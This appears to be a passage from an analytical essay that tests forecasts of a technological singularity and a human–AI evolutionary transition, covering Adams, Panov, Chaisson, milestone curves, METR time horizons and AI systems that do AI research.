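In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) observe that AI already shapes what people see, choose, believe and do. They ask whether growing mutual dependence could turn humans and AI into a single unit of evolution. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls the idea "still speculative".

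Dependence alone isn't enough. People depend completely on crops, but people and crops don't reproduce as a unit. According to Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, human–AI pairs would have to vary, reproduce as pairs, and pass on their shared traits. He considers three ways AI might develop.

In one scenario, AI systems persist and improve without producing offspring, roughly as large language models do now through retraining. They could still change which people do well and have children. In another scenario, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as a separate lineage, then form a partnership with humans. The biological model is the merger of two microbes into one cell. The partners' interests could conflict, so the partnership would need some way to punish or exclude cheats.

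Rainey considers the remaining possibility the clearest candidate for a transition that starts within a single lineage. In this scenario, institutions would give every child an AI system derived from those its parents had used. A stable rule for passing on the AI would be enough, so it would not need to be in anyone's genes. Families with better combinations of human and AI might then do better, and natural selection would act on the combination.

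This would be hard to maintain. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that descend from one of those two microbes, can't move to a better cell, but a grown child could switch to a better assistant. Companies also update their products centrally. If every family's AI gets the same monthly update, the inherited differences between them shrink, leaving little variation for selection to act on. Laws or obstacles to moving personal data could make switching harder. Rainey notes that parents already pass on devices and accounts, though he classes this as ordinary cultural transmission.

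Selection on families would also be slow, because it takes several generations and less than one human generation remains before Kurzweil's 2045. Businesses could change faster. Companies compete but don't normally reproduce. Rainey suggests that if a company's routines and knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, people could copy it to start new companies that resemble the old one. The market would then select among combinations of business and AI. These businesses would probably keep the employees who followed the AI's routines.

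In past transitions the parts lost most of their independence. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and now supplies energy to a cell that the nucleus largely controls. Rainey warns that a new transition could leave humans in a similar position, and that having invented AI would not protect them. But his paper doesn't predict that a transition will happen, as the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* points out.

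A new evolutionary individual also need not be a new mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a human–AI combination would need to count as a cognitive individual. The origin of cells with nuclei was a major transition that involved no thinking. Conversely, an AI system could become far more intelligent than people without ever sharing a reproductive fate with them. Either a technological singularity or a major evolutionary transition could therefore occur without the other.

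### Krupkin's signs of the next stage

In *On the Next Stage of Earth's Macroevolution*, Krupkin (2026) looks for signs that a new stage has already begun. He accepts that Korotayev's hyperbola describes the past but doesn't expect it to hold near the singular year. He then asks how a member of the old order could recognise the new one.

Krupkin imagines a microbe that meets an animal. It finds cells like itself bound together in a way it can't understand, in a space where the immune system tries to kill it. A hunter-gatherer who comes across an early city similarly finds strange buildings, crowds of specialists, and fields whose grain he may not take. From such cases Krupkin derives three signs: spaces closed to those who used to lead, a constant flow of incomprehensible "wonders" from those spaces, and unexpected punishments.

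Krupkin, who works in Moscow, looks for these signs in the world of December 2024 and thinks the coalition of Western states shows them. He cites its coordinated policies, its use of banks and currencies as weapons, and its changing social norms. More generally, he proposes that the next stage is a cluster of states coordinated by an ideological movement. He thinks the early Soviet Union with the Communist International also fits this description, and perhaps the Catholic states of the Counter-Reformation.

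Two of these three examples are over, and neither started a new stage of evolution, so the signs produce false alarms. Krupkin accepts that the fall of communism shows not every such alliance succeeds. The signs also depend on the observer, because almost any powerful bloc will seem closed, baffling and punitive to its rivals, and much of his evidence is things Moscow objects to. He admits that the Western coalition has not yet produced a flow of wonders. AI laboratories might fit that sign better, but he leaves the role of language models for later work. His signs have no thresholds or dates, and he doesn't claim to predict when a new stage will begin.

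### Chaisson's energy rate density

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson argues in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) that energy rate density measures the complexity of everything from galaxies to computers. Energy rate density is the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. The table gives his rounded values in ergs per second per gram, where 10,000 equals one watt per kilogram.

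| System | Energy rate density |
|---|---|
| Stars and galaxies | 0.01–100 |
| Plants and animals | 1,000–100,000 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 40,000 |
| Farming societies | 100,000 |
| Industrial societies, about 200 years ago | 300,000 |
| Modern people, world average | 500,000 |
| Modern people, developed countries | 2,000,000 |
| Commercial airliners | 10,000,000 |
| Military jets | 100,000,000 |

The ranking is plausible up to modern humans, but the measure doesn't distinguish a complex system from one that burns fuel quickly. A 50-gram candle gives off about 80 watts, or 1.6 watts per gram, which ranks it above an airliner. Chaisson accepts that some machines rank above the human brain, because he is measuring complexity, not intelligence.

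Energy rate density is also a poor guide to progress in computing. By his figures, it rose from 64,000 for ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, to 280,000 for a MacBook. This is about a fourfold increase, while computing speed increased by a factor of many millions.

Chaisson plots societies and machines on a graph with two logarithmic axes and, like Kurzweil, mistakes a power law for exponential growth. From the earliest human ancestors to the industrial revolution, his values for societies rise roughly as $1/x^{0.28}$, where $x$ is the number of years before the present.

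Unlike Kurzweil, he doesn't predict a date for the singularity. He thinks evolutionary events are unpredictable even in principle, and he expects energy rate density to follow S-curves, with engines and aircraft already levelling off. He considers a technological singularity real and approaching, but sees "no evidence for an event of singular import or uniqueness" in his data. He regards it as one of many such events, along with the first stars, the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion and language, and not as the culmination of cosmic evolution. He expects humans and machines to coexist, as he says earlier systems did, although coexistence can be very unequal, as it is between mitochondria and their host cells.

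Chaisson may well be right that AI is not the final stage of evolution, but his graph is weak evidence for it. His measure barely reflected the progress from ENIAC to the laptop, so it could also fail to reflect an intelligence explosion.

Chaisson's paper does contain one forecast that works like the one for the pond. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. He calculates that the Earth would warm by 3°C if people released about 4,800 terawatts, or 4 per cent of the sunlight it absorbs. They used about 19 terawatts when he wrote. If the use of non-renewable energy grows by 2 per cent a year, it doubles every 35 years and reaches that level after eight doublings, in about 280 years. The threshold comes from physics and the growth rate from measurement, so critics can check each separately. The forecast would fail if people switched to solar power collected on Earth, because that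 adds no extra heat.

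## What has happened since the lists ended

Most forecasts of a singular year concern the future or the very recent past, but two, made by Henry Adams in 1909 and Panov in 2003, are old enough to compare with later events. The milestone curve for 2029 also implies a number of milestones between 1995 and now, which we can compare with the number that have occurred.

### Adams's dates, 1921 and 2025

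Adams finished *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* on 1 January 1909, and it later appeared in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He took the word "phase" from the chemistry of ice, water and steam and applied it to human thought. A very long Religious Phase came first, followed by a Mechanical Phase that began around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. An Electric Phase would come next, and then an Ethereal Phase, named after the ether, the invisible medium that physicists of the time believed carried light.

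Adams assumed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the phase before it. If the Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the Electric Phase would last about 17 and a half years, until 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last another four years or so, and by 1921 thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities". The same rule implies that the Religious Phase, which came before the Mechanical Phase, lasted 90,000 years.

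The result depends almost entirely on when the Mechanical Phase ended. Adams considered three possible dates but worked out the consequences of only the last two.

| End of the Mechanical Phase | End of the Electric Phase | End of the Ethereal Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 1886 | 1890 |
| 1900 | 1917 | 1921 |
| 2000 | 2020 | about 2025 |

He called the effect of the extra century "negligible". The extra century barely changes the length of the last phase, which grows from about four years to four and a half, but it moves the end of the series by more than a hundred years. With the earliest date, the series ended almost 20 years before he wrote.

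*Making AI Inevitable* credits Adams with predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. In his essay, Adams uses this phrase to describe the twentieth century as a whole, as part of a separate calculation in which he gives successive phases the values 6, 36 and 1,296 and then squares the last one again. The year 2025 appears three pages later, where he argues that the exact dates hardly matter, and he doesn't single it out as a forecast.

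The square-root rule also has a basic mathematical fault, because its result depends on the unit of time. If the 300 years are expressed as 3 centuries, the square root is 1.73 centuries, and the Electric Phase would last until 2073. If they are expressed as 3,600 months, the square root is 60 months, and the phase would end in 1905. Even in years, the rule gives no singular year, because repeated square roots of 300 approach 1, so every later phase would last more than a year and the series would never end. Adams reached a limit in 1921 only because he stopped at his fourth phase. The milestone curve doesn't depend on the unit, because it divides the remaining time by a fixed ratio.

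In 1917, when Adams had predicted that physicists would start to think in terms of the ether, they were giving it up because Einstein's theory of relativity did not need it. Quantum mechanics followed within about five years of 1921, the year he had predicted thought would reach its limit. Adams had left room for very different outcomes, from a long stationary period to human control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale". If one arrangement of the formula failed to fit the facts, he wrote, it was for the physicist "to try another".

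### Panov's date, 2004

Panov calculated a singularity date of 2004, plus or minus 15 years, which gives a range of 1989 to 2019. If each interval between revolutions was 2.67 times shorter than the last, as he estimated, revolutions should have followed the information revolution of 1950 in about 1984, 1996 and 2001, and then at ever shorter intervals until 2004.

In his paper on post-singular civilisations, Panov wrote that "we are now in the time of the Singularity". He also described the singularity as a period covering roughly the first half of the 21st century, which moved the latest possible date from 2019 to 2050. He justified this by citing other arguments that gave similar dates, including the population formula, whose predicted date of 13 November 2026 has passed.

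Panov expects this period to be a "crisis of crises". To survive it, a civilisation has to restrain aggression, limit consumption, cooperate across the planet and make care for nature almost instinctive. He sees early signs of this in the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and in the sterilising of spacecraft bound for Mars. He also mentions a Russian woman who unsuccessfully sued NASA in a Moscow court for crashing a probe into a comet. None of these signs has a threshold, so they can't show whether the change began in 2004, later or not at all yet.

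The same paper gives two examples of extrapolations that failed. A participant in the American space programme predicted a space station for 25 to 100 people after 1985. In 1963 the writer Stanisław Lem calculated that, at the rate of growth at the time, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about 50 years. Lem didn't believe this would happen and used it to argue that the growth of science had to slow down. Panov says the space forecast failed because it extrapolated from the pace of the mid-20th century, which nobody could maintain, but his own forecast of 2004 also extrapolated from a past pace.

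### Four milestones due, and perhaps one delivered

When the last milestone on the Modis-Kurzweil list arrived in 1995, 34 years remained before 2029. At the end of 2026, two years remain. On Korotayev's curve, each milestone divides the remaining time by about 1.95, so the number of milestones due in between is

$$\frac{\ln(34/2)}{\ln 1.95} \approx 4.2$$

| Milestone after the internet | Year when the curve puts it | Years since the previous one |
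|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2011 | 17 |
| 2nd | 2020 | 8 |
| 3rd | 2024 | 4 |
| 4th | 2026 | 2 |
| 5th | 2027 | 1 |

All the later milestones, infinitely many of them, would have to occur in 2028. Each should be about as important as the industrial revolution, because the method treats all milestones as equal.

The curve for Panov's list is even more demanding. It puts milestones in 2010, 2019, 2023 and 2025, and an unlimited number in 2026.

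Someone who wants to extend the Modis-Kurzweil curve, and already knows which dates to fill, will usually find something important near each one. Recent events match the first four dates in the table to within about a year: smartphones and social media were spreading quickly in 2011, the Covid-19 pandemic and the first mRNA vaccines came in 2020, generative AI was in wide use by 2024, and AI agents were doing long programming jobs with little help by 2026. But it is hard to argue that the smartphone changed human life as much as the steam engine and the factory did.

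Modis, who compiled the original list, would not accept these four. His 2025 paper combines artificial intelligence, big data and social media into one milestone, dated 2023, and counts nothing else after the internet. He also thinks it unlikely that anyone has overlooked a recent milestone, because people immediately recognised the importance of most of them, such as the internet and AI. The transistor, which is on his list, is a counterexample. When Bell Labs announced it in 1948, *The New York Times* gave it a few paragraphs at the end of a column of radio news.

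Another difficulty is that he dates a milestone to when society began to feel its effects, which can be years after the discovery. If something discovered in 2024 turns out to matter as much as DNA, nobody may know until the 2030s. This delay could explain the absence of the third and fourth milestones, but it is a weaker explanation for the absence of the first and second.

No recognised authority can settle the matter. Modis names four scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, who each suggested one or two additions to the new list. He took this as tacit approval of the rest. A group of historians or economists might well have chosen differently.

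Listing deep learning in 2012, chatbots in 2022 and agents in 2026 as separate milestones would not solve the problem. By the same standard, the transistor, the integrated circuit, the personal computer and the mobile phone would each need an entry, as would the steam engine, the railway and the telegraph. Those entries would raise the rate of milestones in the 19th and 20th centuries too, so the AI entries would not show the increase since 1995 that the curve requires.

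That AI may turn out to be more important than the industrial revolution doesn't support the curve either, because the curve predicts only how often milestones happen, not how big they are. One enormous change in 2023 counts as one milestone, just as the fall of Rome does.

Accepting AI as a milestone makes the curve fit worse. The curve predicts a gap of 17 years after the internet, but Modis's dates give 28, which is 69 per cent longer. Among the 26 gaps to which Korotayev fitted the curve, the largest error was for the gap after the first stone tools, which was 54 per cent longer than predicted. Adding the new gap and repeating his regression moves the singular year from 2029 into the 2040s. The simpler formula that Bellina and colleagues used, with the slope they found for this list, gives about 2050.

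The shortage of milestones counts more against 2029 as the date of an explosion than against hyperbolic growth in general. The standard error of that date was about 17 years. A curve with the same constant but a singular year of 2046, one standard error later, would require only one milestone by now, in about 2020, and AI in 2023 would fit that quite well. Korotayev would also expect a shortage, since he thinks the slowdown began decades before the singular year.

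### Whether AI progress has the right shape

Another defence of the curve is that AI is now accelerating towards a date around 2029. One can check this by measuring how long AI capabilities take to double. On a curve of the form $C/(t^* - t)$, the doubling time is always half the time left until $t^*$. If $t^*$ is the start of 2029, the doubling time is two and a half years at the start of 2024 and one year at the start of 2027. For other powers of $t^* - t$, the fraction is different, but the doubling time still falls linearly to zero at $t^*$.

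METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known series. It tracks each system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives an average doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The shrinking doubling time appears to fit hyperbolic growth.

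One can estimate when the pace would reach zero by treating each average as the pace in the middle of its period and extending a straight line through two of them. The line through the 196-day and 89-day figures reaches zero in early 2027. The line through the 131-day and 89-day figures reaches zero in early 2026, which has already passed without an infinite time horizon. This method is crude because the three averages share much of their data, but it shows that they are weak evidence for any particular date.

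Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which reduced the figures for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. The doubling time may have stopped shrinking, or the figure of 89 days may have been too low. Either way, the evidence favours a change from slower to faster growth around 2024 over a doubling time that shrinks steadily towards zero.

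This series will be difficult to follow much further. As Ord notes, METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, and METR warns against using them to estimate longer horizons. A hyperbola and an exponential differ most near the singular year, and the measurements become unreliable just before then.

Ord also explains how a measure like this could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system makes six mistakes in 100 hours of work, and the number falls by two each year:

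| Year | Mistakes in 100 hours | Hours per mistake | Hours without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17 | about 94% |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | about 96% |
| 3 | 2 | 50 | about 98% |
| 4 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The third column follows a hyperbola with a singular year, while the fourth rises steadily to 100 per cent. Both describe the same system, which has become reliable at one kind of work. Physicists call a singularity like the one in the third column a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of measure. Ord regards the time horizon as roughly this kind of measure. A system with an infinite horizon could still be bad at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas.

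The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. With data up to September 2026, Epoch puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Like METR's series, the index seems to have sped up once, around 2024, and then kept rising at about the new rate.

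A straight line on such an index could still reflect exponential growth, because the scale may be logarithmic. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings rise in a straight line while the underlying odds of winning grow exponentially. But he also shows that a logarithmic scale can't make a singularity look like a straight line, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. For a hyperbola ending in 2029, the yearly rise in the index should have nearly doubled between September 2024 and September 2026 if the scale is logarithmic, and more than tripled if it isn't.

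Epoch's figures show no such increase, but two years is a short period and a few systems determine the slope. The best score rose by about 11 points a year between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Taken alone, these three systems would suggest acceleration. The index is therefore modest evidence against a singular year of 2029, and it cannot rule out a later one.

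Clear evidence that doubling times are shrinking would not establish whether growth will reach infinity either. In one of Ord's examples, a quantity grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If this pattern continues, the quantity grows as $e^{0.05t^2}$, where $t$ is the number of months. This is faster than any exponential, and the doubling time keeps falling, but the quantity is finite on every date. Whether a quantity reaches infinity depends on its entire future course. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period without strong assumptions about the formula the growth follows.

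### AI systems that do AI research

The intelligence explosion Good described requires AI systems to improve AI systems, which has begun on a small scale. Ord lists cases in which AI has found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, written code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them.

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic is reporting on its own product in both cases, and it used its own models to make the second estimate.

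When AI does a larger share of the work, research does not speed up in proportion. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the research goes at most twice as fast, because the other half, such as choosing questions, waiting for training runs and interpreting results, takes as long as before. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on the harder parts in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they support the view that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging it.

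Ord describes how an explosion might look if AI takes over the rest. At first, capabilities grow exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI does more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and the doubling time falls. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate and eventually levels off, so there would be no singular year.

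The minimum length of a round of improvement varies greatly with what is being improved. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving the training of the model itself takes months, and developing a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. The fast improvements probably run out of gains quickly if the slow ones make no progress. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their training rounds take, which would be more useful for dating an intelligence explosion than any list of milestones.

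In a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so in the model the singularity comes four years after AI takes over. To predict its date, one has to know when AI can do the work and how long the first doubling takes, and neither can be worked out from the dates of the Cambrian explosion and the Renaissance.

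Ord doubts that such a process could get near infinity, since chip factories take time to build and improvements get harder to find. But he warns that the process could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, a decade of progress would happen every year.

### Coincidence and confirmation

An intelligence explosion beginning in 2029 would match the date Korotayev's curve gives, but it would be weak evidence for the curve. The date has a standard error of about 17 years, so its usual 95 per cent range runs from the mid-1990s to the early 2060s. An explosion at any time in that range would agree with the curve.

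The curve predicts that major changes of every kind will come more and more often until the singular year. If AI took off in 2029 after only one milestone since 1995, the pattern used to derive that date would still be wrong, even though the date was right.

The first milestone after the internet shows how easily a forecast can seem successful. These are the dates that different authors' formulas give for it:

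| Formula | First milestone after the internet |
|---|---|
| Modis's exponential | 2009 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2011 |
| Bellina and colleagues' stepwise model, with the list's dates corrected | 2025 |
| Modis's logistic | 2033 |

Modis dates AI to 2023, two years before the third forecast. This close match is weak evidence for the combinatorial theory behind that forecast, because all four formulas come from the same list and every date between 2009 and 2033 is within seven years of at least one of their forecasts. Before the correction, the same model gave 2045. Bellina and colleagues themselves warn against using their fitted parameters for long-term prediction.

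Adding AI to the list of milestones moves the singular year into the 2040s. By another coincidence, this is close to 2045, the year Kurzweil calculated without using the milestones.

To confirm the theory, a forecaster would have to predict what will happen and when, in a way that distinguishes the theory from its rivals. Some AI forecasts come close to this. For example, if time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will be eight times as long in a year, which anyone with suitable tasks can check. These forecasts use data on computing power, task performance and research progress, so they could be right even if every list of milestones is worthless.

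*Making AI Inevitable* questions whether AI forecasts are so different, arguing that disagreements about transformative AI come mainly from beliefs about history and technological change, on which technical experts have no special authority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, expects a radical change provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is possible. In 1983 Vinge went further and claimed to be more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would happen. His claim has the same weakness as the milestone curve, because without a mechanism it is hard to know what would count against it.

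The criticism is fair for forecasts made decades ahead, which all assume that some trend will last. It applies much less to forecasts for the next year or two, because forecasters soon see their mistakes and can correct them. The milestone curve gives them few chances to do this, because by the usual standard there was one possible milestone in 31 years.

The milestone curve could also be right while the AI forecasts are wrong. AI might stall in 2027 for lack of data, money or electricity, and then cheap fusion power, a treatment for ageing and the first artificial organisms might all arrive in 2028. That would fit the curve better than an intelligence explosion would, and no one could have foreseen it from the trend in METR's time horizons.
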